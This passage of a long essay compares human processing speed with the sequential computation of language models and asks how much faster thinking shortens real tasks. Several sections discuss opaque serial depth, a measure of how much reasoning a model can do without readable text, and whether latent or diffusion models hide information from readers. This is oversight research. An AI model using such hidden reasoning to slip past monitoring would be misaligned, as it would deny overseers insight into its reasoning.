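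On this view, people who control their attention well are both quicker and better at reasoning, but being quicker does not make them reason better. The study can't establish what causes what, because it only measured how people differed. Its attention tests also used brief displays and deadlines, so they may have measured speed as well, although the researchers tried to adjust for that. At least one other group could not separate speed from attention control in its tests.

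Der and Deary's results are less favourable to the attention theory. After they adjusted for average reaction time, the variation in a person's responses had almost no relation to test scores. But lapses of attention raise the average as well as the variation, so this adjustment may also remove the effect of lapses. On the simple test, the measure of variation was also hardly repeatable from one occasion to the next.

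### Genes, health and tricks

Speed and intelligence could also share a cause. Twin studies can test for shared genes by checking whether one twin's speed predicts the other's test score better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. The Cambridge handbook cites a 2001 paper in *Behavior Genetics* that attributes such an association to common genetic factors. This doesn't establish whether the genes affect intelligence by speeding up the brain or affect speed and intelligence separately.

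Poor general health is another possible explanation, since it could both slow reactions and impair reasoning. A 2007 paper by Rabbitt and colleagues reported that damage to white matter (the insulated fibres that connect brain regions) accounted for all of the age-related decline in speed but not the decline in intelligence. At least in old age, then, people can lose speed and reasoning ability for partly different reasons.

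Some people also get shorter inspection times by noticing apparent movement, without seeing the lines any better. In the usual test, the two lines hang from a bar and the mask extends both to the same length, so the shorter line grows more and can seem to move. Researchers disagree about whether using this cue changes the correlation between inspection time and intelligence. Tsukahara and colleagues avoided the problem by placing the lines at random heights between two bars, so that the mask extended them both up and down. Nettelbeck (2001), in *Correlation between inspection time and psychometric abilities*, concluded that inspection time measures something relevant to intelligence, but not the speed of a single mechanism.

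### Drugs that speed people up

The best test of whether faster processing causes higher intelligence is to speed people up and see whether they reason better. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018, *Faster, but not smarter*) ran a double-blind experiment in which they gave volunteers nicotine through the skin to speed up their processing. Any gain in speed did not carry over to mental ability.

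A small gain in speed would be hard to detect in test scores even if speed did cause intelligence. If a drug cut four-choice reaction time by 20 milliseconds, about a fifth of a standard deviation, the correlation in Der and Deary's 50-year-olds would predict a gain of only about 1.5 IQ points.

Nicotine may also speed up movement rather than thinking. Science Norway's *Nicotine worsens processing ability* describes a University of Copenhagen experiment in which 24 non-smokers answered faster on nicotine, but their processing got worse once the researcher excluded movement speed. If that is right, we can learn little from nicotine experiments about what faster thinking would do.

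### Why people slow down with age

Der and Deary tested 2,196 people in three age groups.

| Age | Simple reaction time | Four-choice reaction time | Average test score out of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 290 ms | 539 ms | 39 |
| 50 | 318 ms | 623 ms | 36 |
| 69 | 354 ms | 729 ms | 28 |

Ian Deary and Stuart Ritchie, writing for the British Academy, say that processing speed declines faster than any other mental ability, and that choice reaction time slows steadily from early adulthood. But reaction time also includes movement, and it depends on how sure people want to be before they answer.

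Von Krause and Radev (2022) separated these parts using the drift-diffusion model, in which a decision ends when accumulated evidence reaches a threshold. Their data came from 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80 who had sorted words and pictures into categories online. Average reaction times were shortest at about age 19, then rose by about 6 milliseconds a year until the early sixties, a total of about 260 milliseconds.

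Time spent on seeing and moving rose by about 2 milliseconds a year, which explains about a third of the slowing. People also set higher thresholds as they got older. In the model's formula, the reported change adds roughly 170 milliseconds, which accounts for the rest of the slowing. The rate at which people gathered evidence, which von Krause and Radev call mental speed, rose until about 30, stayed nearly level until 60, and then fell.

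The study found the same slowing of reaction times from early adulthood as earlier research, but it gives a different explanation for much of that slowing. It used one task, and an outside researcher told Medical Xpress (2022) that other tasks might show a different pattern. Another said that the decline after 60 might partly reflect early Alzheimer's disease. The study also compared people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations could look like ageing.

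"Mental speed" in this model is also different from the speed of a brain's parts. Faster parts would shorten a decision without making it more accurate, while stronger evidence would do both. If the evidence in the earlier example became twice as strong and the noise stayed the same, accuracy would rise from 88 to 98 per cent and the average time would fall from 0.76 to 0.48 seconds. This would count as greater mental speed in the study, although nothing in the person's brain needs to run faster.

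### From small differences to a thousandfold speed-up

The differences in speed between people are tiny compared with those that writers on digital minds discuss. Among Der and Deary's 50-year-olds, someone two standard deviations quicker than average would have a four-choice reaction time of about 437 milliseconds, 1.4 times as fast as the average. These data don't show what happens at ten or a thousand times the average speed.

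People who differ in speed also differ in attention, health, knowledge and brain organisation, but speeding up one mind would leave all of these the same. The strength of the correlation between speed and intelligence therefore doesn't show whether a speed-up would be useful or would make a mind reason better.

Under the working-memory theory, if every process in a brain ran a thousand times faster, an item would fade in two milliseconds instead of two seconds, and a mental step would take 0.2 milliseconds instead of 200. The person could still use the item for only ten steps. Speeding up the steps without making the item fade faster would improve the mind's design as well as its speed, because the person could use the item for more steps.

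A uniformly faster mind would still do better on any task with a deadline. Ten minutes on the Scottish ability test would amount to nearly seven days for a mind running at a thousand times human speed, or more than two and a half hours for each question. It could check every calculation and try many approaches to the harder questions, but it might miss a question about a word it had never learned.

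## How many steps a language model takes in a second

Language models already answer many of the same questions as people, and the leading ones write about 50 tokens a second. A brain can fit about 100 neural steps of 10 milliseconds into a second, so comparing the two depends on how many steps a model takes, one after another, to produce each token.

### Why a model has to write things down

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each new token up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can also use stored results from earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that if the model works something out at layer 60, only layers 61 and above can build on it when the model processes later tokens.

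A model with 80 layers can apply at most 80 layers in sequence before it must output a token. A longer question does not add to this sequence, because the model processes all of the question's tokens in parallel. Each token the model writes is fed back in as input, however, so it can add another 80 layers. A problem that needs 200 layers of dependent work takes at least three passes, and the model has to write at least two intermediate results along the way. A chain of thought of 1,000 tokens can be up to 80,000 layers deep.

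Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a shallow circuit can, so it can't solve some problems unless it writes out its reasoning. The proofs apply as the input grows without limit, so they don't show how long a task a particular model can do without written reasoning.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, mention a way to train a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in a single pass. The text gets shorter, but the pass has no more layers than before, so this works only until the steps fill them.

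### Counting the steps in one pass

A layer is a crude unit because it contains many operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead measure opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations a model can perform between one piece of readable text and the next. They designed this measure to estimate how much reasoning a model could do without anyone seeing it, but it is also useful for measuring speed.

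Multiplying two numbers, adding two numbers and applying a simple function to one number each count as one step. Adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Steps |
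|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The network performs 47 operations in total, but no chain of dependent operations is longer than nine.

They then did the same calculation by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google DeepMind. The results are upper bounds.

| Model | Weights | Steps in one pass, at most |
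|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. These depths are for the longest text each model accepts, but text length accounts for only 340 of the 11,662 steps in the largest model.

Sheffield and colleagues use slightly different rules, under which any function of two 32-bit numbers counts as one step. They give a formula for a standard transformer:

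depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. Each layer performs about four sums in a row over roughly d numbers, which gives the first term. The second term comes from a sum over all the tokens the layer looks back at, and the constant 17 covers everything else. A model with 80 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880 steps.

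If d doubles to 16,384, the matrices that work on these lists have about four times as many weights, but the depth rises by only 320 steps, so a bigger model is not necessarily much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years, and that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps. They would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

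Sheffield and colleagues say that the count overstates the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, because the model performs some long chains of operations that involve very little computation.

Developers have instead made the chains longer by having models write more. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per test task at its highest effort setting, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000. In a model with 80 layers, writing 27,000 tokens would make a chain of up to 2.2 million layers.

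### How fast models write

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* measures how quickly tokens from the two frontier models arrive from each developer's own service once the answer has started. Astra generated 44 to 54 tokens a second, depending on the effort setting, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 generated 50 to 52. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* lists 78.1 tokens a second for the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's model.

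Specialised hardware runs language models much faster. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second, a figure that Artificial Analysis verified. That was 23 times the speed of the median provider, which implies about 43 tokens a second for the same model on ordinary hardware. NVIDIA reports that its Groq 3 LPX system ran Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, at a median of 3,431 tokens a second, as measured by Artificial Analysis.

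The other figures come from the companies that make the hardware. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026), Amazon says its Ergo model generates more than 400 tokens a second on Amazon's usual AI chips and up to 2,200 with a new chip that keeps the weights in on-chip memory. Taalas, a start-up, claims more than 17,000 tokens a second for each user of its HC1 chip. The chip has a single small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into its circuits, much as Gwern Branwen suggested.

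| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Time per token | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's service | 44 to 54 | 19 to 23 ms | yes |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's service | 50 to 52 | 19 to 20 ms | yes |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 1 ms | yes |
| Ergo, Amazon's fastest mode | up to 2,200 | 0.45 ms | no |
| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 0.29 ms | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas HC1 | over 17,000 | 0.06 ms | no |

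The number of tokens per second can be higher than the number of passes per second, because speculative decoding can yield several tokens for each pass of the large model. NVIDIA lists speculative decoding among the ways to run the Groq system. If each pass yielded four tokens on average, 3,431 tokens a second would take about 860 passes.

### Layers against neural steps

The comparisons below are rough calculations, not published results. They assume one pass per token and a model with 80 layers, as in Llama 3 70B. Other large models have a similar number of layers. For example, *Inkling-mini-bf16*, by tbmod, gives 66 for Inkling, an open model from the company Thinking Machines.

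At 100 tokens a second, such a model completes 8,000 layers a second, one after another. If a neural step takes 10 milliseconds, the brain completes 100 steps a second, so the model takes 80 times as many. The table shows how this ratio changes with the model's speed and the length of a neural step.

| Tokens per second | Layers per second | Lead over 1 ms neural steps | Lead over 10 ms neural steps | Lead over 100 ms neural steps |
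|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,000 | 4× | 40× | 400× |
| 100 | 8,000 | 8× | 80× | 800× |
| 1,000 | 80,000 | 80× | 800× | 8,000× |

Frontier models are in the top row. The Taalas chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, so at 17,000 tokens a second it would complete about 544,000 layers a second. That is about 5,400 times as many steps as a brain takes in a second at 10 milliseconds a step, though Llama 3.1 8B is far less capable than frontier models.

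This comparison counts one layer as one neural step. A layer may do more than that, since it lets each token use information from all earlier tokens. A neuron may also do more than a simple sum. The comparison by elementary operations allows for both possibilities.

### Elementary operations against neural steps

Adding a neuron's 1,000 inputs in pairs takes ten rounds, and comparing the total with its threshold takes one more, so a neural step is about 11 elementary operations in a row. With 10,000 inputs it would be about 15. At 11 operations a step and 100 steps a second, the brain performs about 1,100 operations in a row each second. The 80-layer model has a depth of 6,880, so at 100 tokens a second it performs 688,000 in a row, about 625 times as many.

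The lead is about eight times larger than in the count by layers, because a layer contains 86 operations in a row and this simple neuron contains only 11. If neurons do more than add, the lead shrinks. The seven-layer network that imitates a cortical cell needs 140 operations in a row per run. Each run takes in a stretch of earlier input, so one run might be enough for a whole neural step. But if the exact millisecond of every spike matters to the next cell, the network has to run every millisecond.

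| What a neuron does | Operations in a row per second | Lead at 50 tokens a second | Lead at 100 | Lead at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1,000 inputs every 100 ms | 110 | 3,100× | 6,300× | 63,000× |
| Adds 1,000 inputs every 10 ms | 1,100 | 310× | 630× | 6,300× |
| Adds 1,000 inputs every 1 ms | 11,000 | 31× | 63× | 630× |
| Runs the seven-layer network every 10 ms | 14,000 | 25× | 49× | 490× |
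| Runs the seven-layer network every 1 ms | 140,000 | 2.5× | 5× | 49× |

For a frontier model writing 50 tokens a second, a lead of 25 to 300 times seems most plausible. A real neuron does more than add, but the seven-layer network is an upper bound on how much more. The model's 6,880 steps are also an upper bound, and the lead would be smaller if a shallower circuit could do the same work.

Even these leads are far below the ratio of clock speed to firing rate. At 688,000 operations a second, each operation in the chain takes about 1.5 microseconds, or roughly 1,500 ticks of a 1 GHz clock. Each operation takes much less time on the fastest hardware. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives Gemma 4 31B a depth of at most 13,750 steps per token, so at 3,431 tokens a second it could perform up to 47 million sequential operations a second, about one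 every 21 nanoseconds.

### How little passes from one token to the next

These counts treat a chain of thought as one long calculation, but very little information passes from the top layer back to the bottom one. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits, and usually much less, because most tokens are easy to predict from the text so far. At 16 bits per number, the 8,192 numbers that the top layer produces take up about 131,000 bits. Nearly all of this information is lost to later passes, since a standard transformer doesn't store its top layer's output.

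The next pass can reuse the stored results from the lower layers. But Wang and colleagues point out that if the model needs to do more work on a result from near the top of the stack, it has to either write that result out in tokens or compute it again. Some of the 8,000 layers run each second therefore repeat earlier work.

A person who multiplies 47 by 8 in four mental steps of 200 milliseconds each takes 0.8 seconds. A model that writes "40 × 8 = 320, 7 × 8 = 56, 320 + 56 = 376" produces 17 tokens, if each number, sign and comma is one token. At 50 tokens a second that takes 0.34 seconds, so the model is 2.4 times as fast as the person, although it completes 40 times as many layers per second as the brain completes neural steps. A model that can get the answer in a single pass takes 20 milliseconds, which makes it 40 times as fast as the person.

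A brain has no such bottleneck between its neural steps, because many cells can pass on their signals together at each step. Its conscious steps may be more like a model's tokens, since people also seem to carry only a few items from one to the next.

### Looped models

Several newer designs change how much computation a model can do before it produces output. A looped transformer runs each token through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, has 22 layers and runs each token through them twice, for a total of 44 layer passes (Raschka, *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*). Thinking Machines released an open looped model, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026.

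Looping twice doubles the number of layers per token but also roughly doubles the time per token, so the number of layers per second stays about the same. The advantage is that the first loop passes its whole list of numbers to the second, whereas a standard model would have to pass on its result as a token.

Press reports suggested that Astra uses loops. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models, but the chief scientist's statement implies that it is at most twice as deep as GPT-4. On that evidence, a guess of 80 layers could be too low, but probably not by a factor of ten.

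### Models that reason without words

Latent reasoning removes the bottleneck of feeding only a token back into the model at each step. Wang and colleagues propose a full-bandwidth transformer that still writes a token, but mixes it with the top layer's full list of numbers and feeds the mixture back into the bottom layer. This takes two extra matrix multiplications per token, less than 1 per cent of the computation in a pass.

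Training such a model is harder. A standard transformer trains on every position in a text at once because the text is already written, but with feedback, each position needs the finished result from the one before. Wang and colleagues worked around this by running the whole text through the model two or three times and giving each position the preceding position's result from the previous run. When they used at most two runs, the feedback became unstable over longer chains. Using three runs for just 3 per cent of the training batches fixed this.

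Their billion-weight models matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning. The experiments were small, so this is modest evidence that the narrow channel holds models back, but we would expect shorter reasoning if a model no longer has to write down everything it will need later.

Wang and colleagues note that a given number of tokens takes about as many sequential steps with feedback as without it. So the number of steps per second hardly changes, but each pass can build on much more of the previous one.

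Opaque serial depth, however, rises greatly, because the chain of operations no longer has to go through readable text. Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps. A model as deep as Gemma 3 27B that took 1,000 such steps could perform about 11.7 million operations in a row without writing any of them down, compared with at most 11,662 in a single pass.

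### Models that write many tokens at once

Text-diffusion models can write more than one token per pass. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind built from a Gemma 4 model, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all in each pass until they form text. Later words can influence earlier ones, and the model can replace a word it has already chosen. According to Engels and colleagues, it takes at most 48 passes per block and usually 12 to 16, while an ordinary model needs 256 passes to write as many tokens.

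If each pass took 20 milliseconds, a 256-token block that needed 16 passes would be ready in 0.32 seconds. The model would produce 800 tokens a second but make only 50 passes a second. Multiplying 800 by the number of layers would therefore overestimate the length of the chain of sequential steps in each second by a factor of 16.

DiffusionGemma's opaque depth depends on whether people can read the list of numbers that each pass sends to the next for each position, along with the current guesses. If they can't, the chain through all 48 passes has up to 608,016 steps, 28.6 times as many as in the matching Gemma 4 model. If they can, the figure is 23,571, or 1.1 times as many as in the Gemma 4 model. Engels and colleagues tested whether the lists are readable by cutting each one down to the eight most likely tokens for its position. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics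 and science.

That is good evidence that DiffusionGemma does not depend on hidden information in the lists, although many of the eight tokens were hard to interpret. The finding may not hold for other designs. Engels and colleagues say that DiffusionGemma's training and architecture push the lists towards representing words, and that a model trained differently could be much harder to read.

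## What faster thinking does to the time a task takes

A language model writing 50 tokens a second probably performs 25 to 300 times as many sequential operations per second as a brain, and faster hardware could widen that lead. But few tasks consist only of thinking. Some people expect even very fast digital minds to finish most jobs only a few times faster, because laboratories, machines and other people would not speed up. Others reply that a fast mind would rearrange the work to spend less time waiting.

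### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic comes from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used it in 1967 to argue that adding processors speeds up only part of a program. Suppose a task takes one day and a share p of the day goes on thinking. If thinking becomes k times faster, it takes p/k of a day. Everything else still takes 1 − p, so the task now takes (1 − p) + p/k, and

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

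If thinking takes 90 per cent of a task's time and becomes 1,000 times faster, the task takes 0.1 + 0.0009 of its original time, so it gets done about 9.9 times as fast. If thinking takes half the time, a mind that thinks a million times faster finishes the task only about twice as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | 10× faster thinking | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
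| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |
| 99.9% | 9.9× | 91× | 500× | 999× |

However large k becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p). For a task that is 90 per cent thinking, the limit is 10, so it hardly matters whether digital minds think a hundred or a million times faster than people. The difference matters a great deal when thinking takes nearly all the time. A mind 1,000 times faster finishes an eight-hour job 500 times faster only if the job includes no more than about 29 seconds of waiting.

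### What keeps its own pace

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that these AIs would still have to wait for experiments, because "the world only moves so fast". Cell cultures can take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and some human studies take decades. Scientists often need the result of one experiment to design the next, so a project such as a cure for cancer may have what he calls an "irreducible minimum" duration.

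He lists other limits besides waiting. Laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits slow down even inventions that work. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and thinking longer about the same data may not help. Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, are hard to predict far ahead, however clever the forecaster is. In these last two cases Amdahl's law overestimates the speedup, because it assumes that enough thinking would finish the thinking part of the job.

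Amodei rejects the idea that fast AI would change little as firmly as he rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days.

### Changing how much of the job is waiting

Amdahl's law treats p as fixed, but its value depends on how the job is done. Amodei expects outside limits to hold AI back at first, but he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. For instance, it might develop tests on cells that replace experiments on live animals, or simulations that predict how a drug will act in people.

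Amodei thinks a shortage of ideas slows biology more than experiments do. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

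A fast mind could also prepare experiments before it knows which ones it will need. Suppose a scientist has 1,024 possible explanations, and each test rules out half of those that remain. A test takes a week to design and four weeks to run, and the best next test depends on the last result. Finding the right explanation takes ten tests in a row, or 50 weeks. A mind 1,000 times faster would design each test in ten minutes, but running all ten would still take 40 weeks.

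Now suppose it runs the next test at the same time as both of the tests that might follow it. These three tests cover two rounds. Covering five rounds at once takes 31 tests, and covering all ten takes 1,023.

| Tests run at once | Rounds | Total time, one person designing | Total time, mind 1,000× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 3 | 5 | 35 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 70 weeks | 8.1 weeks |
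| 1,023 | 1 | 1,027 weeks | 5 weeks |

The person's best plan takes 35 weeks and the fast mind's takes 5, so the fast mind is seven times as fast. With the original plan, it would have been only 1.25 times as fast. The gain doesn't require faster thinking, because 1,023 ordinary scientists designing one test each would also finish in five weeks. Either approach requires paying for 1,023 tests instead of ten, and no plan can take less than the four weeks needed for one test.

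Amodei makes a similar judgement about biology as a whole. He thinks AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others. He says both are guesses. Nobody can show in advance whether a particular delay can be avoided.

### Chess as a test of thinking time

A chess program never has to wait for an experiment, because it can work out the result of any move from the rules. Chess therefore shows how much extra thinking helps when nothing else limits the player. Players' strength is measured on the Elo scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent against them, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 200 points above should score about 76 per cent.

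*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traces chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. That is about 73 points per doubling, enough to score 60 per cent against the weaker version. The engineers who built Deep Blue had estimated 200 points per tenfold increase. The 242-point figure probably overstates the effect of computing power, because programmers also improved their methods over those decades.

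Tests that change only the thinking time avoid this problem. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Its developers had the program play 10,000 games against itself at each setting, with one side given twice as long per move as the other. The last column of the table shows the scores converted to Elo.

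| Time per move for the slower side | Its score against the side with half the time | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1 second | 54.0% | 28 |
| 4 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |
| 16 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

Doubling the time always helped, but about a third as much at the longer settings as at the shorter ones. If each further doubling kept adding 16 points, a version that thought 1,000 times faster would gain about 160 points and score roughly 72 per cent against the original. At 73 points per doubling, it would score over 98 per cent.

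Ordinary chess shows the same pattern. The engine in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) plays at 1,658 Elo when it picks a move without searching ahead, and at 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a hobbyist's series of more than 110,000 games, the gain for Stockfish, a leading chess program, shrank with each doubling of the search until it almost vanished, though the results for the longest searches rest on only a few hundred games. Part of the reason may be that very strong programs mostly draw with each other, which leaves few games for the better one to win.

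Programmers have also compared speed with parallel work. *Stockfish 8*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, reports a 3,000-game test in which one processor thread had twice as much time as two threads working together. The single thread scored 51 per cent, a lead of about 6 Elo points. Doubling the time was worth about 90 points under those conditions, so adding the second thread helped nearly as much as doubling the speed of the first. The work of choosing a move divides well because different threads can examine different moves, though it may divide less well among larger numbers of threads. Another forum discussion, *SMP SF Formula*, gives a gain of 179 points for eight threads over one, or about 60 per doubling, although the conditions were different.

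### Writing software and shipping it

Software development is a useful real-world case because AI has already made one stage of it, writing code, much faster. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the developers' output 21 to 30 weeks after they adopted the tools, relative to what it would otherwise have been.

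| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for others to review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The figure for commits includes agents that work unattended, while the figure for releases covers only autocomplete and agents that a developer supervises, because an unattended agent can't publish a release itself. Without the unattended agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent.

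Autocomplete and supervised agents together raised the number of lines of code about elevenfold. If that meant writing code became 11 times faster, while everything else stayed the same speed, Amdahl's law would give 30 per cent more releases when writing is about a quarter of the work. This is only a rough estimate, because agents also tend to write longer code for the same job.

Demirer and colleagues use a model in which developers combine the output of each stage with their own effort at the next, for example by reviewing it. They estimate that the two substitute poorly for each other. If a stage's output rises by θ per cent when the previous stage supplies 1 per cent more, even an unlimited supply multiplies the stage's output by at most (1 − θ) to the power −1/3. The limit is 1.26 when θ is 0.5 and 2.15 when θ is 0.9. This calculation holds people's effort at each stage fixed. Developers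 who spend less time writing can spend more on reviewing, so the real limit is probably higher.

The study is observational, and developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to work harder. To test for this, the researchers looked at Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Developers who adopted it made 23 per cent more commits in the long run, a much smaller increase than among the AI users. Releases rose gradually, so the effect might have grown after the 30 weeks. The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either many of the new apps are poor or people need time to find them.

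An earlier experiment gave an even less favourable result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced developers took 20 per cent longer with AI tools in the first half of 2025 (METR 2026). Its follow-up, which began that August, has not produced a reliable figure for newer tools, largely because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured speed-up too low.

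None of these studies measures how fast the AI itself ran, but Demirer and colleagues separate supervised from unattended agents. Supervised agents, which speed up one developer's work, raised commits by 109 per cent. Unattended agents, which can run alongside the developer like extra workers, added 34 percentage points.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports a much larger speed-up. Sumner created Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and wanted to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust to prevent a common kind of memory error. He estimated that three engineers would need about a year. With about 64 copies of an Anthropic model, he produced a version in 11 days that passed all of Bun's tests. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had an interest in the result looking good.

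Finishing in 11 days instead of a year is about 33 times faster, and nearly all of the gain came from running many copies. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, or about 11 tokens a second each, well below the 50 or so that a frontier model can write. At that pace, a single agent would have needed nearly two years. Three engineers working 2,000 hours a year would work 6,000 hours, while 64 agents running day and night for 11 days worked almost 17,000. By Sumner's estimate, each agent therefore did about a third as much per hour as an engineer would have. The comparison is rough, since 64 was the peak number of agents and most of them were reviewing or correcting other agents' work.

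The agents also got in each other's way. Some ran commands that disturbed the others' unfinished changes, and one slow file search could freeze the computer's disk for minutes. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating the code took about two days and fixing the errors that stopped it compiling took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into getting the code to pass the tests on six kinds of computer.

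Users waited much longer than 11 days for the first stable release. *Bun 1.4* (2026), which announced it, is dated 20 August, 98 days after Sumner merged the new code into the main version. In that time the team ran 11 rounds of security review, tested the code with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. It also added unrelated features, so the rewrite doesn't account for the whole delay. Even so, if the agents had translated the code instantly, the release would have come only about two days earlier.

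The job suited AI unusually well because it had two things most new software lacks: an old program that defined exactly what the new one should do, and a test suite of more than a million checks that could test each attempt automatically.

### Which tasks gain most and least

The share of time spent waiting and the way the work can be divided both affect how much faster a task gets done. The table gives rough judgements for five kinds of task.

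| Task | Gain from faster thinking | Gain from more copies |
|---|---|---|
| A long calculation in which every step needs the one before | Almost the full speed-up | Almost none |
| Choosing a chess move | A better move, with less improvement from each doubling | Nearly as much as from speed, at least for a few copies |
| Translating a program that has thorough tests | Large until building and testing take up most of the time | Large |
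| Testing many possible drugs on cells | Saves the planning time | Large if there are enough laboratories |
| Following patients for ten years to see who falls ill | Very small | Very small |

Mathematical proofs are among the best candidates for a large speed-up, because they need no experiments and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Proofs also often contain long chains of dependent steps.

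Tasks that end with a person's approval gain much less. If an engineer takes an hour to review a change that took nine hours to write, an AI that writes it instantly makes the whole job ten times faster. If the AI's code is harder to follow and the review takes three hours, the job is only about three times faster. Making the AI write faster would not shorten the review, but better automatic checks could.
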